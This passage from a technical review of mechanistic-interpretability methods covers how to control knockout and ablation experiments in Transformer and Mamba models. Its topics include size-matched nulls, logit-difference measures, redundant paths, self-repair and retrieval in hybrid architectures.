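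### Blocking other edges in the same layers

*Deneb-Vritra* compares many kinds of edges in the same layers. It examines Laya, a model that reads a text and a question and chooses among several options. Each option has a name, a description and a marker token, from which the model computes the option's score. To test whether the model follows the name or the description, the researchers moved each name to another option's description. A fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the correct name and the wrong description in 67% of 320 questions.

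They defined ten kinds of edges and blocked each in windows of four layers. The table shows some results for layers 14 to 17 of 28. The last column gives accuracy on the original questions, where the names and descriptions agree.

| Edges blocked | Follows the moved name | Correct on original questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 90% |
| Marker reading its own name | 16% | 90% |
| Marker reading its own description | 86% | 88% |
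| Marker reading the text | 68% | 90% |
| Marker reading the question | 67% | 91% |
| Marker reading other options | 67% | 90% |
| Name reading its description | 72% | 90% |

Blocking the marker's access to the name changed the choice, but blocking its access to the text or the question did not, so a block at these layers does not always disrupt the model. The two control blocks also removed more edges, because the text made up 38.5% of the tokens and the question 14.9%, while an option's name and description together made up only 2.5%. Blocking the description had the opposite effect to blocking the name, which general damage would not explain.

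To avoid picking a window that looked good only by chance, the researchers also selected components on two types of question and tested them on two others. On the test questions, blocking the name in layers 14 to 17 still reduced name-following from 75.0% to 19.4%. The data are synthetic and the study covers one architecture, so the result is mainly useful as a good example of how to run controls.

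The same study includes an example of general damage. On the two held-out types of question, removing the 40 attention heads that most promoted the name lowered name-following from 75.0% to 40.6%, while removing 40 random heads lowered it only to 70.0%. Removing the top 80 lowered it to 29.4%, but accuracy on the original questions also fell, from 90.3% to 41.9%. The further drop in name-following is therefore weak evidence that the additional heads read names, because the model also got much worse at its ordinary task.

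### Random sets and confidence intervals

A single random set is a poor control because random sets differ. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) blocks the edges between a cultural item and the identity associated with it in selected heads, then repeats the block 100 times with random heads. The p-value is the share of random trials with an effect at least as strong. The study also blocks the edges between the item and an identity *not* associated with it, to test whether blocking any edge in the same heads would have the same effect.

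Kadir and Sonntag compared each of two of their 100-head sets with 250 random sets that had the same number of heads from each layer. Preventing the selected heads from reading the image lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.12 more when the image was relevant than when it was not. The random sets had almost no effect, and the selected sets were 17 to 19 standard deviations above them. Sets designed to cause general damage, including whole layers and sets of 400 random heads, produced a difference of at most 0.025.

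They also redirected the heads' attention to a chosen part of the image and measured how far the answer followed. Individual random sets of heads scored between −0.34 and +0.84, so a comparison with only one random set could have made the selected heads look either very effective or useless.

A confidence interval over prompts shows how much the estimate depends on which prompts the researcher happened to choose. In the bootstrap method, the researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the prompts, allowing repeats, and recomputes the result. *Back to the Question* does this 10,000 times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The interval doesn't account for the choice of random heads, and even a narrow one doesn't show whether a drop reflects reliance or damage, because damage can be just as consistent across prompts.

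### Matching the size of the disturbance

Kousar and Zia's control, the size-matched null, keeps the place and size of a disturbance but removes its relation to the block's content. Mean ablation changes the values in a block's output channels by replacing the output with its mean. The null shuffles these changes among the channels. For example, if the ablation changes three channels by 3, 0 and −1, the null might change them by −1, 3 and 0. If the null does as much harm as the ablation, the ablation's harm doesn't show that the model needed that block's content.

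The test used 50,000 images. The table shows the accuracy loss in percentage points for the smallest MambaVision model, which has six Mamba and six attention blocks. The nulls for the groups use the same shuffle for all blocks in a stage of the network, so that the blocks' disturbances add up as they do in the real ablation.

| Removed | Real ablation | Size-matched null |
|---|---|---|
| One block, on average | 0.34 | 0.35 |
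| All six Mamba blocks | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| All six attention blocks | 20.6 | 7.8 |

For single blocks, the average difference between the real ablation and the null was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Ranking the blocks by importance from the real ablations alone would mostly have shown where the model is fragile. Removing a whole group did far more harm than its null, so the blocks do carry content the model needs. This is encouraging for knockouts over several layers, but it doesn't show that any particular window passes the test.

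The null can detect content in single blocks. In DeiT-Small, an image model that uses only attention, real and null damage differed significantly in seven of twelve layers. Part of the contrast with MambaVision arises because MambaVision loses so little accuracy when one block is missing. Relative to the damage, content affected its accuracy about as much as it did in Swin-T, another attention model.

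Shuffling can itself be unusually harmful if it puts large changes into channels that normally hold small values. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the drop was 10.1 points with the shuffled null and 1.4 with the real ablation. Kousar and Zia therefore also used a null that keeps each change in its channel but flips some of the signs, and the result for MambaVision was nearly the same. The number of shuffles also mattered, since three blocks in the largest MambaVision model seemed to carry specific content when compared with one shuffle but not with ten.

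A similar control could be used for knockout in Mamba language models. The researcher would record the changes that the block makes to the last token's SSM output in each layer, then rerun the model with those changes shuffled across channels. If the shuffled changes lowered the probability of "Apple" just as much in the same layers, the location of the drop would reflect fragility. If they lowered it much less, Endy and colleagues' reply would be far stronger.

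### Probability and logit difference

The third premise concerns the measure. Before the final softmax, the model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. The logit difference is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer, such as "Apple" minus "Google". In the made-up example below, two blocks lower the probability of "Apple" equally but have different effects on the logit difference.

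| | "Apple" | "Google" | "the" | Probability of "Apple" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No block | 3 | 1 | 1 | 79% | 2 |
| The model no longer knows which company | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 26% | 0 |
| The model no longer expects a company name | 3 | 1 | 4 | 26% | 2 |

Both blocks produce a relative change of −67%, but only the first removes the fact. After the second, the model's output still favors "Apple" over "Google" as strongly as before.

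Zhang and Nanda found that probability and logit difference can disagree about factual recall in GPT-2. They restored MLP outputs after replacing the subject with a similar one, and compared the total effect at the last subject token with that at the middle subject tokens. The effect at the last token was 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference, which suggests that the middle tokens matter almost as much.

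They measured absolute changes in probability, whereas the knockout studies of factual recall mostly use relative change. Relative change depends only on the change in log-probability, so a fall of 0.5 in the natural log always gives −39%. Two weaknesses of log-probability that Heimersheim and Nanda describe therefore apply to relative change too. It can't distinguish support for one answer from support for a whole class of answers, and it barely changes while the model is nearly certain. If there are only two possible answers, lowering the logit difference from 4 to 2 reduces the right answer's probability from 98% to 88%, a relative change of −10%. Lowering it from 0 to −2 reduces the probability from 50% to 12%, a relative change of −76%.

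*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) instead divides the change in log-probability by its starting size. According to the study, this makes the same change look larger for a more confident model. A fall of 0.1 is −100% from a starting value of −0.1, but only −5% from −2. Curves from different models can therefore differ in height just because the models differ in confidence.

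General damage can also lower logit difference. If a block brings all the scores closer together, the right answer's lead shrinks, just as it would if the model had lost the fact. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that in patching experiments that start with the wrong answer ahead, the same damage looks like an improvement. They recommend computing several measures and checking the individual scores, though when the measures disagree, they trust logit difference most.

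### Why the located path may not be the best place to edit

Endy and colleagues suggest that knockout in Mamba can highlight the best places to edit facts in the model. This doesn't follow even if a drop shows real reliance, because an edit can work somewhere other than where the model normally carries the information.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J knows. They used causal tracing to measure how much information about each fact each layer held, then edited the fact with ROME, which slightly changes one weight matrix so that the model gives a new answer for a particular subject. If a fact's location were a good guide to where to edit, edits should work best in the layers where tracing finds the fact.

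They found no such relationship. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. ROME achieved over 96% of the possible improvement in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation among those layers for tracing to explain. But this consistent success also supports the main point, because edits worked in many layers where tracing had not found the fact.

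Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where the model carries a fact, while editing shows where a change can override it. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and forcing them onto noisy prompts, using four editing methods. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in editing success.

Sharma and colleagues applied ROME to Mamba. Mamba's blocks have no MLP, so the researchers tried editing three matrices in each layer: the projection into the convolution and SSM, the projection into the gate, and the output projection. They tested 2,000 facts and scored each edit on whether the new answer became more likely than the old one, whether this held when they reworded the prompt, and whether facts about similar subjects stayed the same.

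Editing any of the three matrices worked well over a range of early to middle layers. Activation patching had suggested editing the gate, because its effects were the most similar to those of a Transformer's MLP. But gate edits suddenly became less effective in some middle layers, and editing the output projection gave the best results overall. Sharma and colleagues note that the block's output had also shown a stronger effect than the gate at the last subject token. Activation patching therefore helped to some extent, but the strength of the effect was a better guide to the best matrix than its similarity to an MLP's effect.

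The layers where editing worked less well also fit the blocking results. Edits to the gate and output projection became less successful after about layer 43, and the late drop from blocking the subject came at layers 43 to 48. Once the last token has begun to read the subject, it may be too late to change what the model stores there. Knockout could therefore help show the latest layer at which an edit can work, even if it doesn't identify the best one. These comparisons use averages over many facts, so they don't test whether location predicts the best layer for editing an individual fact. Hase and colleagues found no relationship at that level.

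Two studies from 2026 found similar gaps with other ways of changing a model. Kadir and Sonntag found that the heads their model needed most were no better than random heads for steering its answers at the strength they tested. *Deneb-Vritra* trained another version of Laya on questions with altered names, which made it follow the descriptions, and then copied half of its layers into the version that followed names. Copying layers 14 to 27, which include the window found by knockout, achieved 65% of the improvement, while copying layers 0 to 13, which lie outside it, achieved 66%. In a second pair of models, the later half worked better, achieving 45% of the improvement compared with 21% for the earlier half.

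The retrained version also kept the path from name to marker that knockout had located. When the researchers blocked its markers from reading the descriptions, it again followed the moved names in more than half of the questions. Training had changed the model's choices by strengthening a competing path.

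## When no drop hides reliance

A model may use a path even when blocking it changes nothing. If a researcher blocks "by" from reading "Beats Music" in a range of layers and "Apple" stays as likely as before, the fact may have arrived through another path, or later layers may have made up for the loss.

### Two paths that carry the same fact

Suppose a toy model can move the fact to "by" along two paths. On the direct path, "by" reads from "Music". On the detour, "owned" reads from "Music" in an early layer, and "by" reads from "owned" later. Each path adds 6 points for "Apple", and a later layer caps the total at 6.

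| Path blocked | Points delivered | Points after the cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 |
| Direct path | 6 | 6 |
| Detour | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

In the toy example, blocking either path alone causes no drop, but blocking both makes the model answer incorrectly. To describe this, we distinguish three properties. The model *uses* a path if the path carries the fact to the prediction in a normal run. A path is *necessary* if blocking it alone makes the model answer incorrectly. It is *sufficient* if the model still answers correctly when all the other paths are blocked. Here the model uses both paths and each is sufficient, but neither is necessary.

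The last column would be the same for a model that uses the detour only when the direct path fails. Blocking alone can't distinguish the two models. The researcher also has to measure what the detour delivers in a normal run, which is 6 points in the first model and none in the second.

### Blocking both paths or keeping only one

Joint blocking shows how two paths combine. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the drops from blocking each path alone, and $d_{12}$ the drop from blocking both. The interaction is

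$$d_{12} - d_1 - d_2.$$

| Arrangement | First blocked | Second blocked | Both blocked | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the fact | 0 | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Two separate halves that add up | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Two steps in a series | 6 | 6 | 6 | −6 |

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found a series of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B. When the model answers a multiple-choice question, one head gathers each option at the line break that ends it, and a head in the next layer reads from the line breaks to find the right letter. The researchers removed all later layers and every other head in these two layers. This reduced model needed both heads to do clearly better than guessing, which would score about 25%. It answered 66.3% of the questions correctly with both heads, 24.4% without the first, 25.6% without the second, and 25.6%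 without either.

The same heads look less essential in the complete model. When the model had to look up one of 20 key-value pairs, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the first head and to 62% without the second. The comparison isn't exact because the task is different, but other heads probably do some of the same work. Whether a component is necessary therefore depends on which other components the researcher leaves in place.

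Joint blocking can also reveal many small contributions. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), which studies models that must choose between prior knowledge and what a picture shows, reports that removing a group of 21 heads from Qwen-VL 7B changed some of its answers. For 85.5% of these, removing any single head was not enough to change the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

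Removing single heads still reduced the lead of the answer from prior knowledge by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so the heads don't necessarily hold copies of the same information. Each head may add a separate part, with the answer changing only when enough parts are missing. Counting changed answers can make these additive contributions look like copies, so researchers should also measure the lead.

Joint blocking is difficult because the researcher must choose which paths to block together. Ten paths form 45 pairs but 1,023 possible combinations, and testing only pairs would miss a fact that travels along three paths. A keep-only test, which leaves one path open and blocks the rest, needs only ten runs, and the researcher doesn't have to guess which paths carry copies of the fact.

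Geva and colleagues ran such tests on GPT-2, measuring how often attention at the last token produces the answer. The rate was 68.2% without a block, 44.4% when the last token could read only itself and the final subject token, and 37.7% when they blocked only the final subject token. The path from that token is therefore important, but it is neither fully sufficient nor always necessary.

A keep-only test is more convincing when the answer survives than when it doesn't. The test removes almost everything the reader normally receives, and in a Transformer it also moves all the attention weight to the few sources that remain. A failure may therefore reflect damage from the blocking rather than information missing from those sources.

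Bick and colleagues also applied a keep-only test to Mamba. In Llama and two Mamba-based models, they let the gathering heads read only within each option and the later heads read only from the ends of the options. They report that accuracy matched that of the unmodified models. In Mamba, however, more units carried out the second step. The reduced Llama needed only one head to reach 98% of its original score, while Falcon-Mamba-7B needed four channels to reach 86%. Blocking a single channel in Mamba is therefore more likely to cause no drop in accuracy, even if the channel contributes.

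### Detours through other tokens and layers

Information can get around a block through another token, or directly in a layer outside the blocked window. The diagram shows both routes when attention from "by" to the subject is blocked in layers 20 to 28. The layer numbers are made up, and in this example only "Music" passes on subject information.

```
layer        Beats   Music   is   owned   by
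12                     o --------> o             detour, first step
18                     o --------------> o       direct, before the window
20–28                  o - - - X - - - > o       direct, blocked
24                                 o --> o       detour, second step
32                     o --------------> o       direct, after the window
```

The second step of the detour lies inside the window but stays open, because the researcher blocked only edges from the subject. If there is no drop, the model doesn't need the direct edges in layers 20 to 28 while the other routes are open, but it may still need information about the subject. In Mamba, the short convolution and the decay leave more routes open within each layer.

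The line breaks in multiple-choice questions are an example of a detour. In the keep-only test, the later heads could attend only to the line breaks, not to the words of the options, and the models still answered well. A researcher who blocked just the edges from those words to the last token could wrongly conclude that the options don't matter. The distracting pictures in *Back to the Question* also had an indirect influence, through the text that followed them.

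Geva and colleagues' results also show that information can move between tokens in layers outside the blocked window. When the last token could read only itself in the blocked layers, attention still produced the answer for 32.9% of prompts, presumably because the token had received the necessary information in other layers. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this leakage but note that the edges they found critical are critical despite it. Leakage therefore weakens only the conclusion that an edge is unimportant.

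To test for a detour, a researcher can block either of its steps together with the direct path. Blocking "by" from attending to "owned" also removes the information "owned" carries about the relation. Blocking "is" and "owned" from attending to "Music" in the early layers is more specific, because both words keep their own information. If this block and the direct block each have little effect alone but cause a large drop together, the detour probably carries a second copy of the information from "Music".

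### Self-repair

Detours exist before the researcher intervenes, but a model's later layers can also respond to the intervention. Kevin Wang and others saw this in 2022 in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about John and Mary. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) recounts that when they removed the heads that copy the right name, backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally work against the right name did so less. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between layers of Chinchilla 7B and called it the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrows its heads. Researchers now usually call it self-repair.

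A knockout measures what remains after any such response. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the initial damage from the response on the same kind of sentence. They silenced heads that support the right name and measured how far its lead over the wrong name fell, using the logit difference. Their accounting is

$$H = D - R - B - N,$$

where *H* is the measured fall and *D* is the direct contribution of the silenced heads. *R* is the support that returns because opposing heads subtract less, *B* is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and *N* is the effect of the final normalization.

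In GPT-2 XL, silencing the ten most important heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Of that, 0.32 came from weaker opposition and 0.51 from the other heads and MLPs, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization.

The researchers then compared six Pythia models trained on the same data. After a direct loss of 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model recovered completely and ended with a slightly larger lead than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, 0.38 logits of that loss remained. To see what the responses contributed, Gupta and colleagues ran a similar ablation while holding selected heads at their normal outputs.

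| Pythia model | Direct loss | Measured fall | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and opposing heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the 1B model, removing heads that supported the right name *increased* its lead by 0.23 logits. A researcher who looked only at the output could conclude that these heads were harmful. When the responding heads were held at their normal outputs, the lead fell by 0.82, close to the direct loss. But holding heads fixed is also an intervention, and it affects everything that follows. In the 2.8B model, it made the fall twice as large as the direct loss, so the last column isn't a pure measure of the silenced heads' importance.

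A similar experiment could help interpret a knockout that shows no drop. The researcher would block the edges, find the later components whose support for "Apple" rises, and repeat the knockout with those components held at their normal outputs. Holding *all* later components would be a mistake, because the answer may depend on how some of them process the blocked information.

### Backups that were active all along

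Self-repair can happen without the model detecting damage or switching on a backup. Suppose one group of heads adds 4 points to the right name's lead, and a later head subtracts half of what it reads from them. The lead is 4 − 2 = 2. If a researcher silences the group, the later head has nothing left to subtract and the lead falls to 0. The measured drop is only 2, although the group contributed 4 points.

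Ahmad and colleagues tested whether self-repair generally works this way. Four models judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' values gradually and measured the contributions of later units. If *λ* is the strength of the original signal, a unit that always opposes it in proportion should follow a straight line,

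$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda,$$

with a negative slope *γ*. In the example above, the later head contributes −2 at full strength and 0 when the signal is gone, so *γ* is −2 and its own contribution is 0. A unit that switches on only after damage would stay level until some threshold.

Of 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at two intermediate strengths fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Normalization, which Rushing and Nanda identified in 2024 as a partial cause of self-repair, explained at most 4.5% of the response.

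An independent experiment on GPT-2 small supports a graded response. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) weakened the primary heads in four equal steps and measured how much the model lost when the backup heads were also removed. This loss rose almost linearly, from 0.047 with the primary heads intact to 0.104 with them fully silenced. So the backups helped a little even in the normal run, unlike the later head in the example, which opposed the right name. Silencing the primary heads reduced the right name's lead by only 9%, from 2.58 to 2.36.

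Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that all self-repair is the release of existing opposition, but their evidence is narrower. It comes mainly from single-word verdicts, and they chose units whose weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the line, which leaves three unexplained.

### The place of intervention

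An intervention may miss a component's importance because it changes the wrong property of that component. In Jiang and Zhang's study of the opening marker, changing the step sizes of the selected Mamba-2 heads did far less damage than silencing the same heads' output. A researcher who tried only the first intervention could have dismissed heads that the model relies on.

The small effect also shows less than it seems to, because the heads could still write tokens into their states. Mamba-2 computes the step size from an input-dependent part and a learned constant, and the intervention set only the first part to zero, so the heads kept a default step size. In Mamba-1, the intervention with the same name set the whole step size to zero, so the selected channels stopped updating. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the loss just after the marker by 1.71 nats, nearly as much as the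 1.87 from silencing the output. Jiang and Zhang added this comparison after their planned experiments, so it needs confirmation on other models.

Other heads also mattered, since silencing a second set that had little overlap with the selected heads did at least as much damage. The few shared heads might have caused both effects, so the researchers silenced only the unshared heads in each set. In the larger model, silencing the first set's unshared heads still raised the loss on line breaks by 6.58 nats more than silencing random heads did. For the second set, the difference was 1.68 nats. For the tokens just after the opening marker, only the first set's unshared heads had a clear effect.

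This problem differs from the one in the toy model because silencing either set did a lot of harm, which wouldn't happen if the sets were interchangeable copies. The first successful ablation found heads that the model needs, but not all of them. A large drop in one place doesn't rule out a drop elsewhere.

### Which layers retrieve information in hybrid models

Hybrid models show why it matters whether a component is necessary, sufficient or both. Afendulev and colleagues found that the attention layers' memory was enough for most lookups, while the recurrent memory alone was not. Several studies have tested the layers themselves.

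Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, asked three hybrid models to find a sentence hidden in a long text. When the researchers disabled all attention heads while the models answered, accuracy fell to zero. Repeating the text and question in the prompt didn't help.

They also edited attention weights in RecurrentGemma-2B, which normally scored 50.3%. Zeroing the weights on the hidden sentence while the model answered lowered the score to 3.7%. Zeroing all the other weights instead raised it to 85.7%, perhaps because this removed distractions. But when attention was also turned off while the model read the prompt, keeping only the weights on the hidden sentence gave just 17.0%. Attention to the hidden sentence was therefore necessary, but whether it was sufficient depended on what the model had processed earlier.

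Bick and colleagues obtained a more selective result in Zamba2-7B, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention. They zeroed the last token's row of the mixing matrix in nine attention heads and left all Mamba layers intact. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy on tests of general knowledge stayed at about 70%. The stable general-knowledge scores make general damage to the model an unlikely explanation for the drop.

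Removing whole layer types is harder to interpret. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026), removing either attention or recurrence from two small hybrid models lowered scores on several benchmarks to near chance, but removing an equal number of random layers or components lowered average accuracy about as much.

Michalak and Abreu's experiments show that recurrent layers cannot perform retrieval alone, but this does not establish their conclusion that these layers contribute nothing to it. In *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026), both types of layer were necessary in four other hybrids. Removing just the first recurrent layer from these models reduced accuracy on a lookup task to 5% or less, with every attention layer in place.

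Zeng and colleagues then looked for the layers that determine *which* item the model retrieves. Each prompt listed eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, they removed the token-mixing part of three recurrent layers just before an important attention layer. The model still answered every question correctly in the main prompt format, but the right answer's lead over an alternative fell from 23.8 to 11.6. The share of the next attention layer's attention that went to the right pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06, and later attention layers found the answer instead.

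To test how much these recurrent layers matter in a normal run, the researchers transplanted the layers' last-token output from a prompt about another key into the original run. The model then answered with the other key's value in 99% of cases. When intact, the layers therefore control the lookup, even though the model can answer without them. The researchers repeated both tests on other Qwen3.5 models, removing or transplanting several groups of recurrent layers together in the two largest, and got the following results.

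| Qwen3.5 model | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 6% | 99% |
| 2B | 41% | 100% |
| 4B | 94% | 70% |
| 9B | 92% | 98% |
| 27B | 100% | 98% |
| 35B, with 3B active per token | 34% | 75% |

Among the first five models, removal mostly did less harm as size increased. This seems to conflict with Gupta and colleagues' finding that larger Pythia models repair less of the damage. The tasks, architectures and interventions all differ, but the measure may also explain part of the contrast. Zeng and colleagues' table shows the number of right answers, and the 9B model kept nearly all of them while losing half its lead. Comparing the leads at every size would show whether the larger hybrids recover more or just start with larger leads, which can shrink further before their answers change.
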